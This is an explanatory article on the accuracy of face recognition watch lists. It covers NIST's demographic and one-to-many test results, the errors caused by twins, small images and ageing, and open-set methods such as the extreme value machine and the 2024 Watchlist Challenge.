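So far, every stranger has had the same chance of a false match. In practice the chance depends on who the stranger is and who is in the gallery, because people of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry tend to look more alike to the software. Grother replaces the single FMR with a product of three terms:

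number of false positives = who is searched × who false-matches whom × who is enrolled

The first term lists how many people from each group the system searches for, the middle term is a table with an FMR for every pair of groups, and the last term lists how many people from each group are in the gallery. To get the FPIR for one group, the operator multiplies its FMR against each group by the number of people from that group in the gallery, then adds up the results.

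Grother's example has two groups and a gallery of 100,000 people. For simplicity, people never falsely match anyone from the other group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| FMR within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| FPIR | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| False positives in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

Group 1 has a quarter as many people in the gallery as Group 2 but gets 25 times as many false positives, because its FMR is 100 times as high.

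An average would hide this difference between the groups. The 2,000 searches involve 200 million comparisons and produce 208 false matches, so the overall FMR is about one in a million, the same as in the casino example. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure, and the basic formula would then give an FPIR of about 0.1, which is half the true rate for Group 1 and more than 12 times the true rate for Group 2.

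Grother's figures use the linear approximation, which is slightly too high for Group 1. The full formula gives an FPIR of 0.18, so about 181 of the 1,000 searches would raise an alarm, some with more than one false match.

### How the make-up of a watch list matters

Even if an algorithm had the same FMR within every group, the groups could still get different numbers of false alarms. NIST's note compares two extreme cases to show why.

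In one case, a person is equally likely to falsely match anyone, whatever group either belongs to. Every stranger then has an FPIR of N × FMR, regardless of the list's make-up. NIST says this is widely considered to hold for fingerprints and irises. In the other case, false matches happen only within a group, at the same rate in every group. A stranger's FPIR then depends on how many people from their own group are on the list.

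Suppose a list of 500 has 400 people from one group and 100 from another, with an FMR of one in a million within each. A stranger from the first group has a one in 2,500 chance of a false alarm, and a stranger from the second has a one in 10,000 chance. The first group gets four times as many false alarms per visitor, even though the algorithm has the same FMR for both. If the operator also places most of its cameras where the first group lives, the difference in total false alarms is even larger.

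Faces are much closer to the second case. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which pairing people by age, sex and race gave false match rates about 100 times higher than pairing them at random. But false matches between groups are not always negligible. NIST found significant rates between males and females aged 12 to 20, so an operator needs the full table of group pairs to forecast well.

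Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, studied how a list's make-up affects error rates. They varied the size and demographic composition of galleries drawn from MORPH, an academic collection of face photographs, and searched them with ArcFace, an open-source system. They compared the measured error rates with those predicted from one-to-one results and each gallery's make-up. They consider the effect of a list's make-up most relevant to searches of criminal databases and blacklists.

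That seems right, because such lists rarely reflect the people who pass the camera. But NIST objects that the published work on this effect leaves out algorithms that stabilise their scores. For those algorithms, predictions based on one-to-one results and the list's make-up may fail, as the simpler formula does.

### Measured differences by sex, age and region of birth

The 2019 study by Grother and colleagues is the main source on how large these differences are. They ran 189 algorithms, each at a fixed threshold, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mostly good portraits from US visa, immigration and police files.

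False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Differences in false negatives were usually below a factor of three. Several patterns held for many of the one-to-one algorithms:

- Women had false match rates two to five times higher than men.
- On application photographs, rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe.
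- On US mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for African American and Asian people.
- Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. NIST's *Annex 8* (2019) notes that women aged 65 to 99 often had the highest of all.

Some algorithms from Chinese developers were an exception, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues decline to average over algorithms, which they compare to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami, because an operator normally uses only one.

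The figures for particular algorithms are therefore more useful to an operator, provided the threshold comes with them.

| Test | Algorithm | How the testers set the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, men aged 20–35 born in the same country | innovatrics_011 | Nominal FMR of 0.00003 | FMR of 1 in 24,000 for Poland, 1 in 1,550 for Ghana |
| Search, black men and women aged 20–40 | imperial_000 | FPIR from 0.0003 to 0.3 on white men | FPIR about ten times higher for women |
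| Search, black men and women aged 20–40 | idemia_4 | FPIR from 0.0003 to 0.3 on white men | Much smaller difference |
| Search, eight groups by sex and region of birth | One of many tested | FPIR of about 0.002 on East European women | 44-fold difference |

In Grother's 2026 slides, the FMR among men from Ghana was about 15 times that among men from Poland, while comparing men from Poland with men from Ghana gave an FMR of about one in a million or less. If innovatrics_011 searched a list by making separate comparisons at this threshold, a list of 500 young men born in Ghana would produce a false alarm for more than one in four strangers from the same group. For an equivalent list from Poland, the figure would be about one in 50. A watch list would need a much stricter threshold than the one used in this one-to-one test, but the gap between the groups might remain.

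The 2019 searches with imperial_000 and idemia_4 used galleries with equal numbers from the two groups being compared. NIST's *Annex 16* (2019) explains that this removes the effect of an unbalanced list. The tenfold difference for imperial_000 therefore comes from the algorithm and the faces. The smaller difference for idemia_4 fits the fact that Idemia is one of the developers that stabilise their scores, since lowering the scores of anyone who resembles many people in the gallery should help the groups with the most false matches.

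The eight-group search, also from Grother's slides, compared photographs taken at US border crossings with a gallery of visa portraits, using one threshold per algorithm. He set that threshold on East European women, so the FPIR of 0.002 applies only to them. A buyer who tested a system on that group alone would not learn how often it falsely matches people in other groups.

A fixed threshold can also give groups different miss rates. In NIST's example of two groups whose scores differ, the group with the higher FPIR has the lower miss rate. People in such a group are more likely to be stopped by mistake, and those on the list are also more likely to be found.

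Better cameras would not remove the differences in false positives between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* results page, updated in March 2025, says these differences occur even with pristine photographs because they arise mainly from anatomical similarity. NIST suggests that having too few faces from a group in the training data can also contribute. The page compares 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes) at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall FMR of 0.00003. NIST warns that the effects grow when both the gallery and the people searched include an affected group.

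The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, has emphasised that false match rates stayed below 1% despite the size of the differences. This is a reasonable point about verification, where a traveller faces one comparison, but not about a watch list like the casino's, where a false match rate of 1% would set off an alarm for over 99% of strangers.

The industry's better argument is that NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some algorithms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says that some suppliers of these algorithms already serve the US government. An operator can avoid much of the problem by choosing one of these algorithms, but a good result for one product is not evidence about a competitor's product.

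### What an operator can do about the differences

An operator whose algorithm has uneven false match rates can raise the threshold until the worst-affected group meets the target. Grother and colleagues describe a verification system with a target FMR of one in 5,000, which one group meets while another has a rate five times higher. Raising the threshold brings the second group down to the target, but the system then rejects more genuine users from both groups. The first group's only benefit is an FMR lower than the operator asked for. In a watch-list search, raising the threshold makes the system miss more listed people from every group.

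They accept that an operator might reasonably leave the threshold alone if the affected group rarely appears, as with elderly people at a nightclub. The total number of false alarms stays low, but the risk is no lower for the few elderly people who do come.

Grother and colleagues reject setting a separate threshold for each group. The system could choose the threshold from a traveller's passport, but impostors would then look for stolen passports from countries with low thresholds. Nobody presents a passport to a watch-list camera, so the software would have to estimate each stranger's age, sex and origin, and any error would put that person under the wrong threshold.

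More varied training data may be a better long-term remedy. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that it can work. However, Grother and colleagues did not investigate the cause and say that something else in the algorithms' development may explain the result. They also suggest requiring an iris match as well as a face match, because false matches between irises do not depend on sex, age or race. This would suit a border gate better than a watch-list camera, since irises are difficult and expensive to photograph at a distance.

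### Twins

The FMR for the general population is almost irrelevant to a listed person's identical twin. Grother and colleagues report that identical twins caused false positives at every practical threshold. An ordinary stranger at the casino has a one-in-2,000 chance of an alarm under the formula, but the innocent twin of a listed cheat can expect one on nearly every visit.

NIST added photographs of one twin from each pair to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and then searched for both twins. The enrolled twin usually scored higher, but the unenrolled twin still very often scored above a threshold that would give only one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary searches. The algorithms correctly rejected some fraternal twins, mostly those of different sexes. The results were similar for every algorithm tested.

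Twins are common enough to matter even on a short list. Grother reports that 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and another 2.4% are fraternal twins. If card cheats are twins at the same rate, a list of 500 includes three or four identical twins. Most of their twins will never visit the casino, but one who gambles there every week could cause a false alarm every week.

Software can in principle tell twins apart by skin texture, and Grother and colleagues mention a 2004 patent for doing so. But the method needs high-resolution images, and many systems work with images of 640 × 480 pixels or fewer.

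### Very small images

Poor photographs cause misses, but very poor ones can also raise the score between two different people. Grother shows a face of 32 × 24 pixels that gets a high score against a larger picture of someone else. A standard mugshot in his slides measures 3,000 × 2,000 pixels. He treats the tiny image as outside the conditions for which the software is meant to work, and recommends not passing such images to the neural network at all. He also shows that false matches and misses both rise as a face turns away from the camera.

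This particularly affects watch lists, because a person far from the camera may cover only a few dozen pixels. It also makes forecasts from one-to-one tests on good portraits less reliable, since the FMR at a given threshold may be higher for the images the camera produces. An operator can set the system to ignore faces below a minimum size, but it will then miss any listed person who never comes close enough.

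Grother names low resolution and demographic effects as the two technical components of false positives in real-time identification. His real-world example is the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In December 2023 the commission banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

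## What do the NIST tests on still photographs measure?

NIST's current test of face recognition software is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which replaced the Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2023. It has a one-to-one track for verification and a one-to-many track for gallery searches. Both use still photographs, mostly of people who cooperated in being photographed.

### How an algorithm enters the test

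A developer sends NIST its software as a compiled library, which NIST can run but cannot read. NIST specifies the interface, so the same test program can run every entry. The results show how accurate each algorithm is, but not how it works.

NIST runs the software on photographs it does not share, so developers cannot train or tune their software on them. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that this resembles normal use, because vendors very often have no access to their customers' photographs. A possible exception is a cloud service, where customers upload their photographs to the vendor.

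In the one-to-many track, the software enrols the gallery and may build an index to speed up searches. NIST then submits the probes, counts the errors in the candidate lists, and publishes the results in a table on its website.

NIST runs the test continuously and lets each developer submit a new algorithm every four months, so the rankings can change quickly. In September 2026, a little-known American developer called TrueSight Laboratories rose sharply in the one-to-many rankings, as Singal reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026).

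In October, NIST began requiring a minimum one-to-one accuracy from new entrants to the one-to-many track, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). The rule will keep out less accurate newcomers, so the average result in the one-to-many table may improve even if no algorithm becomes more accurate.

The entries are mostly prototypes from vendors' laboratories, and a customer may be running something else. Versions from one vendor can differ greatly. According to Grother and colleagues, NEC-0 prepares templates much faster than NEC-2 but misses twenty times as many people. Grother warns that customers may keep using old algorithms, and he says in his slides that the benchmarks are not a certification. A vendor's place in the table is therefore good evidence about the version it submitted, but weaker evidence about a system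 that a police force bought five years ago.

### The one-to-one and one-to-many tracks

The two tracks share some photographs but use them differently.

| | One-to-one track | One-to-many track |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled people | None, since the software compares separate pairs of photographs | Up to 12 million people in a gallery |
| Tests of recognition | Pairs showing the same person | Searches for people in the gallery |
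| Tests with strangers | Pairs showing two people of the same sex | Searches for people who are not in the gallery |
| What NIST fixes | False match rate (FMR) | Rank alone, or the false positive identification rate (FPIR) |
| Error that NIST reports | False non-match rate (FNMR) | False negative identification rate (FNIR) |

The rule about same-sex pairs comes from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page about the current test published by Neurotechnology, one of the competing vendors. The two people in a pair may still differ in age and origin, so the stated FMR is lower than it would be for people who look more alike.

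NIST sets each algorithm's threshold on its test photographs, so an operator who uses the same threshold will get a different false match rate (FMR) if the operator's photographs, or the people in them, differ from NIST's.

The thresholds in the two tracks also differ greatly. For mugshots, the one-to-one track allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons. If a search against 12 million people may raise a false alarm for only one stranger in 1,000, the FMR must be about one in 12 billion by the N × FMR rule, which is 120,000 times as strict.

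This is why a low one-to-one miss rate says little about an automated search of a national database.

### The photographs

The one-to-many evaluation that Grother and colleagues described in 2021 used six sets of images. Neurotechnology gives more details about four of them, including the average number of pixels between the eyes, a common measure of how much detail a face image contains.

| Image set | How the photographs were made | Distance between the eyes |
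|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Police portraits of US adults, with an attendant present | 113 pixels on average |
| Profile mugshots | Police photographs from the side | – |
| Webcam | Poorer images from a desktop webcam | – |
| Visa | Portraits of applicants, some of them scanned from paper | 69 pixels |
| Border | Webcam pictures that an officer takes in an immigration lane | 38 pixels on average |
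| Kiosk | Automatic pictures from a registered-traveller machine | – |

The border photographs vary in quality because officers have little time. Strong light behind the traveller can leave the face too dark, and some photographs cut off part of the face.

The kiosk photographs are worse. The kiosks resemble cash machines, and their pictures were not originally meant for face recognition. Many travellers are looking down, some faces are partly cut off, and sometimes another person appears in the background. NIST notes more generally that a camera that does not adjust for height will photograph very tall or very short people at an angle, which makes misses more likely.

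In the one-to-many track, NIST searches mugshots against galleries of up to 12 million people with one photograph each. It searches the border and kiosk pictures against a gallery of visa-style portraits, which holds 1.6 million people according to ROC, an American vendor. The border search is the closest of these to an airport watch-list search, though the travellers have stopped and turned towards the officer's camera.

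### One-to-one results in October 2026

Neurotechnology's page gives the results in NIST's one-to-one table as of 19 October 2026. The table lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers. The median covers the algorithms with a result for the photographs in question.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
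| Visa and border | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, head turned at least 45° further in one | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The choice of algorithm makes a fairly small difference with good photographs. The median developer's algorithm misses about twice as many mugshot pairs as the best one. When both images are border photographs, the median miss rate is 17 times the lowest. A buyer who expects poor pictures therefore has much more to gain from choosing a leading algorithm, and much less reason to trust a vendor's result on mugshots.

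Accuracy starts to decline well before the middle of the rankings. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's first entry ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms on border pairs in March 2026. Its miss rate was 1.08%, about four times the best result in October.

The kiosk photographs remain difficult for every algorithm. The best one fails to match about one genuine traveller in 30, even though the threshold is ten times looser than the one for border photographs.

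The lowest miss rates fell only slowly between March 2023 and October 2026, from 0.21% to 0.20% on mugshots, from 0.16% to 0.14% on visa and border pairs, and from 0.31% to 0.24% on the pairs with a turned head. The leading algorithms may have little room left to improve on good portraits. Some of the remaining mugshot failures could be due to injured faces or wrong labels, which better software would not necessarily fix.

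### Two miss rates for one algorithm

The one-to-many track reports misses in two ways, one for investigation mode and one for identification mode, and the results can be far apart. In an invented example, an algorithm runs 1,000 searches for people who are in the gallery.

| Result of the search | Number of searches | Investigation mode (rank 1) | Identification mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person first, score above the threshold | 960 | Hit | Hit |
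| Right person first, score below the threshold | 38 | Hit | Miss |
| Wrong person first, right person's score below the threshold | 2 | Miss | Miss |

The algorithm's miss rate is 0.2% in investigation mode and 4% in identification mode. The 38 searches in the middle row account for the whole difference.

NIST's real figures show a gap of this size. In the 2021 report, the best algorithms searching 12 million good portraits had rank-one miss rates approaching 0.1%. When NIST allowed a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database, the two most accurate algorithms, SenseTime-004 and NEC-3, missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it. The other leading algorithms in the comparison all missed more than 8%.

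Real searches also produce results like the middle row of the example. In a report that revises NIST's 2019 evaluation, Grother and colleagues found thousands of mugshot searches in which the right person ranked first but scored no higher than some strangers do.

The reported miss rate also depends on which photographs NIST includes in the test. In March 2020, NIST removed some pictures that did not belong in the mugshot sets, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject. This lowered the miss rate of every algorithm. It may partly explain why the 3% to 5% range is lower than the 7.9% given earlier for NEC-3, which comes from a different run.

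NIST publishes rank-based and threshold-based results on separate tabs of its one-to-many page. It recommends the rank-based figures for investigations after an event and the threshold-based figures for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. A watch list also needs the threshold-based figures, so a rank-based figure such as "99.9% accuracy" is the wrong one to quote in a debate about street cameras.

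### Progress in the one-to-many track

Most of the progress came after 2013. Grother and colleagues write that in 2018 at least 30 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from late 2013. Based on discussions with developers, they attribute the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples what features of an image matter. The best algorithms in the 2021 report were substantially more accurate still.

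By February 2023, Idemia had matched 99.88% of searches in the test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The article describes this as 99.88% of 12 million faces, but 12 million is the size of the gallery, not the number of people searched for. The implied miss rate of 0.12% is close to the rank-one figure from 2021, so the result almost certainly comes from investigation mode.

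In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its newest algorithm ranked first in every type of mugshot search, including the one with 12 million people. The company also reported that the algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives neither the error rates nor the mode to which the improvement applies. A 40% reduction could be from 0.5% to 0.3%, which few users would notice, or from 5% to 3%, which would matter a good deal to a border agency.

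Ranking first may also mean less than it used to. The same month, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between developers were narrowing. If the best few algorithms differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point, a buyer can reasonably choose between them on speed, price or false match rates across demographic groups.

### Ageing

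To measure the effect of ageing, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults, then searched with 10.3 million photographs taken up to 18 years later. They used only the more accurate algorithms and reported miss rates at an FPIR of 1%.

The miss rate rose steadily with the time between the photographs. For every algorithm, up to 18 years of ageing increased misses much more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people. Algorithm quality mattered even more, since the best algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than average ones made after four.

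The one-to-one results for 2026 look more reassuring. On mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, the best algorithm missed only 0.19% of pairs, no more than on mugshots in general. Newer software probably explains some of this, but so does the looser threshold. Ageing lowers a person's similarity score gradually, so an old photograph may pass in a one-to-one comparison but fail in a search of millions. Ageing is less of a problem for a detective reading a ranked list, at least until other people score higher than the person sought.

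As a remedy, Grother and colleagues suggest taking a new photograph on a schedule, as passport offices do. This works for people who want the system to recognise them. But a police force cannot ask a fugitive to sit for a new one, so the oldest photographs on a watch list may be of the people who have avoided arrest the longest.

Children's faces change faster than adults', and the 2021 ageing study covered only adults. Grother lists children and long-term ageing among the remaining sources of error in 2026. The border photographs in the one-to-one track now include people aged 12 and over, and the one-to-many track has a category for border photographs taken ten or more years apart. If that category uses the same collection, it will include some people first photographed at 12 or 13 whom the software has to find as adults. An average over all ages could easily hide a high miss rate for this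 group.

### Injury, pose and poor images

The other causes Grother lists are injury and very poor image quality. In 2021, Grother and colleagues similarly attributed the best algorithms' few rank-one misses on portraits largely to ageing, facial injury and bad pictures.

The software used to fail almost completely when heads were turned. By 2021, a few algorithms could match a photograph taken from the side with a gallery of frontal portraits about as accurately as the best algorithms of 2010 could match two frontal photographs, but most could not. Even the better algorithms often had error rates above 20% on the kiosk photographs, mainly because faces were at the edge of the picture or heads were bent far down.

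Grother has also tested the software on photographs of himself. He enrolled a portrait from 2004 in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other pictures. With 15 algorithms from about 2023, the pictures that ranked his portrait first with a high score included one of him in sunglasses and another with his head turned 60 degrees. He repeated the test in 2026 with ten algorithms, and the successes included a full side view from 2014 and a driving-licence photograph from 2021, 17 years after the enrolled portrait.

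A few photographs still caused problems. In one case he was not among the top 50 candidates. In another, only one algorithm found him, at rank 15. There was also a weak hit, where he ranked first but with a low score, as in the mugshot searches described above.

The pictures are all of one man, who chose them to demonstrate what the software can do, so they cannot give an error rate. But they do show that some algorithms can find a person in a very large gallery from a single old portrait and a bad photograph. In the three difficult cases, a patient investigator who looks through 50 candidates might find Grother twice, while an automated system with a high threshold would probably miss him every time.

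### Grother's conditions for a successful search

In the same slides, Grother asks how accurate face recognition is. His answer is that a search will succeed every time if five conditions hold:

- The searcher uses a recent, leading algorithm.
- The database contains a photograph of the person.
- That photograph is no more than X years old.
- Nobody has manipulated the image.
- The image has only limited quality problems.

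He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, attacks, demographics and the details of the application.

Grother does not give a value for X. His own portrait still worked after 17 years, but the ageing results suggest that X depends on the algorithm, the threshold and probably the person's age in the first photograph.

The last condition refers to what he calls the capture envelope, the range of conditions in which he expects the software to work. It covers pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, and anything that hides part of the face. One slide limits turning and nodding of the head to 5 degrees and sideways tilt to 8. The best algorithms now succeed far outside those limits, as the side view from 2014 shows, so the limits are more useful for planning a passport office than for deciding whether a photograph is too poor to identify someone.

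Someone searching a database with a photograph of an unknown person can choose the algorithm and check the photograph for blur or shadow. But they usually can't tell whether the person is in the database, or how old the person's photograph there would be, so a failed search doesn't show that the person is absent.

The conditions also apply only to searches for people in the database, so they guarantee nothing about strangers, who account for almost all watch-list searches.

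### What the test leaves out

The people in the border and kiosk pictures had stopped for a photograph, and the worst results come from the kiosks, which people were using deliberately. None of these tests includes people walking past a street camera, who would be farther away and moving, and might not want to be recognised. NIST separately tests video of people who are not cooperating.

The tests also involve no human operator. NIST counts a hit when the right person is in the candidate list, whether or not a reviewer would have picked that person out. In investigation mode, the measured miss rate is therefore a best case, because a tired reviewer can reject the right candidate. False positives may be less frequent in practice than in the tests, because a careful reviewer may dismiss a wrong candidate before anyone acts on it.

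The mix of people is artificial too. In the 2021 mugshot test, NIST ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in the gallery, as well as searches for people who were. It chose those numbers to measure each error rate well, and they do not reflect how many wanted people walk through a station. As the casino example showed, the error rates alone cannot predict what share of alarms will be right.

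The galleries come from government files, in which someone has checked each person's identity and the photographs follow a standard. A gallery a company gathered from the web would contain group photographs, holiday pictures and wrong names, and nobody would know who was missing from it. Real databases can also hold rotated images and pictures with several faces, according to ID Tech Wire's account of the NIST report.

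Such a gallery might hold dozens of photographs of one person and none of another. NIST used to test galleries that held all of a person's mugshots. After the clean-up in 2020, results were better with a single recent photograph than with all of them. NIST later suspended the test with multiple photographs because it took too much computing. The result might be different for web photographs taken from many angles, since one of them may resemble the probe, whereas mugshots of one person are all much alike.

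In the one-to-one track, the set most like web photographs was "Wild", which showed more than 10,000 people in pictures like those in news reports. The subjects had made no effort to face the camera, and hair or hands covered some of the faces. In March 2023, the best algorithm missed 2.93% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in 100,000, which was 14 times its best competitor's rate on mugshots. The six comparisons in the October 2026 results do not include Wild. The test compared pairs of photographs, so it could not measure how often a search of millions of web pictures would find the right person or return the wrong one.

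## Does accuracy on easier tasks carry over to a watch list on video?

Vendors usually publish scores for matching pairs of photographs or searching good portraits. A buyer who wants to find listed people in live video has to decide how much weight to give those scores. Several studies help because they ran the same software on more than one task.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild and BLUFR

Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities. In the standard test, the software judges whether two photographs show the same person, for 3,000 pairs that do and 3,000 that don't, and its score is the share it gets right. By 2015, the best systems scored above 99.6%, while people scored 99.2%.

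In *Face Search at Scale*, Wang, Otto and Jain (2015) gave this test to a commercial matcher that was among the best in NIST's 2014 evaluation, and it scored 90.35%. They then used BLUFR (Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition), a stricter protocol for the same collection. BLUFR's verification test makes over 47 million comparisons in each trial and sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of different-person pairs match. At that threshold, the matcher accepted 58.56% of same-person pairs.

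The fall from 90.35% to 58.56% comes mostly from the threshold, not from a change of task, since both figures are for verification. A score of 90.35% on balanced pairs means that the two error rates average almost 10%. If they were about equal, the false match rate in the standard test was roughly 100 times as high as in BLUFR.

BLUFR also includes a watch-list test, with a gallery of one photograph each of 1,000 people. At a threshold where 1% of searches for strangers raised a false alarm, the matcher found only 36.44% of the listed faces at rank 1. By the N × FMR rule, that false alarm rate requires a false match rate of about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate used in the BLUFR verification test.

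Wang and colleagues compared the matcher with several neural networks:

| System | Standard accuracy | BLUFR verification (FMR 0.1%) | BLUFR watch list (FPIR 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 90.35% | 58.56% | 36.44% |
| Earlier network by another team | 97.73% | 80.26% | 28.90% |
| Their network | 96.95% | 83.39% | 46.31% |
| Seven of their networks combined | 97.52% | 87.65% | 56.27% |

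The earlier network scored 22 percentage points higher than the commercial matcher on BLUFR verification but almost 8 points lower on the watch list. A buyer who relied on either verification score to choose between them would have picked the system that did worse on the watch list.

Which matcher did better also depended on the type of photograph. On police mugshots, at a false match rate of 0.01%, the commercial matcher accepted 98.5% of same-person pairs, while the team's own network accepted 93.5%, even after retraining on mugshots.

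### The case against thresholding raw scores

Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that many people misunderstand how to reject strangers. The usual method takes a similarity score designed for verification and applies one threshold to everybody. The researchers object that a fairly high score is weak evidence of a match for a face with many near-lookalikes, but strong evidence for an unusual face.

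Their preferred alternative, the extreme value machine (EVM), takes this into account. For each gallery photograph, it finds the most similar training photographs of other people and fits a curve to their distances. It then converts the distance d between a probe and the gallery photograph into a probability that the probe shows the same person:

probability = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

The numbers λ and κ come from the fitted curve. When other people's faces are close by, λ is small, so the probability falls quickly with distance.

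Suppose that A has an unusual face, with the nearest other person at a distance of 0.8, and that B has a common one, with the nearest other person at 0.4. To keep the example simple, let λ be 0.7 times that distance and κ be 5. A probe at a distance of 0.35 from both of them then gets these results:

| Gallery person | Nearest other person | λ | Probability for a probe at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
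| A | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

A threshold on raw distance must either accept or reject both matches, but a threshold of 0.5 on the probability accepts the match with A and rejects the one with B.

### Known and unknown strangers

To test this, Günther and colleagues divided the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild into three groups. The 602 people with more than three photographs formed the gallery. The 1,070 people with two or three photographs were "known unknowns", who are not on the list but whom the system sees in training, like airport staff who walk past the camera every day. The 4,096 people with a single photograph were "unknown unknowns", whom the system has never seen, like ordinary passengers.

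The team compared three ways of scoring the templates from one neural network:

- Cosine similarity measures the angle between two templates and is the usual raw score.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) learns a transformation that draws each person's photographs together and pushes different people apart. It treated all the known strangers as one group.
- The EVM adjusts for nearby faces as described above.

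Cosine similarity, LDA and the EVM were almost equal in closed-set identification, with rank-one rates of up to 96%. When the test included known strangers, cosine similarity lost much of its accuracy at low false alarm rates, while LDA and the EVM did well. When the strangers were new to the system, LDA's accuracy also fell sharply at low false alarm rates, and only the EVM kept most of its accuracy.

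LDA was the best of the three at verification and the worst at closed-set identification, though not by much. A buyer would not have learned from either result that LDA handles familiar strangers well and new ones badly.

Even the EVM found only about 60% of the listed people when one stranger in 100 raised a false alarm. At that rate, a system watching 100 people a minute at an airport would raise about one false alarm a minute and miss about 40% of the criminals on its list.

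The test had weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. The gallery photographs were also training photographs, which favours LDA. The test used about 5,400 photographs of strangers, too few to measure false alarm rates below one in 1,000. The team also tuned the methods on the test faces, although the settings made little difference. At higher false alarm rates, LDA still beat the EVM on new strangers.

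The experiment suggests that a system should adjust raw scores for each enrolled person before applying a threshold. It doesn't show that thresholds don't work, since the EVM needs one too. Some commercial algorithms already adjust their scores to keep false alarms steady as the gallery grows, so the criticism of raw scores may not apply to them.

### The 2024 Watchlist Challenge

*Watchlist Challenge* (Kasım, Boult and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition on more realistic pictures. The photographs were taken at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs over several months, in sun, rain and snow. Most of the people photographed did not know a camera was recording them, and many faces are blurred, turned away or partly covered.

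The watch list had 1,000 people, with ten pictures of each. The test set had 20,534 photographs containing 57,368 labelled faces, and 55% of them belonged to listed people, a far higher share than at any real station or airport. The test may overstate the hit rates. The organisers tried to use test photographs from a different occasion than the gallery pictures, but only about 40% of the listed people appeared on more than one day.

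The software had to find the faces as well as recognise them. If it mistook a patch of background for a face and matched the patch to someone on the list, that counted as a false identification. Some systems make many such mistakes and others make few, so their searches for strangers have no common total. The organisers therefore divided by the number of photographs:

false identifications per image = unlisted faces and non-faces matched at or above T ÷ number of photographs

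This measure can exceed 1. The organisers' baseline system reached 25.6 at its lowest threshold because its face detector produced many false detections.

The test set contains 25,856 unlisted faces, so we can roughly convert the measure into a false positive identification rate (FPIR). At 0.01 false identifications per image, a system makes about 205 in the whole test. If all of them involved real faces, the FPIR would be 0.8%. At 0.1 per image it would be about 8%, and at 1 per image about 79%.

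Four teams entered nine recognition systems. The table gives the share of listed faces that each system identified correctly, first with no threshold and then at four levels of false identifications per image.

| System | Closed-set | 1 per image | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 92.3% | 92.1% | 74.3% | 31.6% | 11.1% |
| MEL | 88.8% | 88.6% | 74.6% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
| DaliFace | 87.1% | 86.7% | 74.4% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
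| DERMALOG, larger detector | 79.0% | 79.0% | 72.3% | 37.0% | 16.4% |
| DERMALOG, smaller detector | 78.7% | 78.7% | 71.4% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| MagFace (organisers' baseline) | 73.6% | 70.9% | 62.3% | 31.4% | 7.2% |
| JointFaceDetectID | 63.2% | 61.8% | 48.8% | 22.8% | 5.2% |
| EnsembET | 51.6% | 38.4% | 26.5% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| EnsembETMN | 38.9% | 26.7% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| ET | 29.1% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

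The organisers ranked the systems by the sum of their four open-set rates, and AdaFace narrowly beat MEL. But a different system leads at each of the four settings. AdaFace leads when one false identification per photograph is allowed, and MEL leads at 0.1 per photograph. Two systems from the German company DERMALOG each lead at one of the two stricter settings, although both were well behind in the closed-set test.

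DERMALOG's software discards faces that are too blurred or covered to give a reliable match. This limits it to identifying about 83% of the listed faces, so it loses the closed-set contest. The discarded faces probably include many that would cause false matches, so discarding them helps when few false identifications are allowed.

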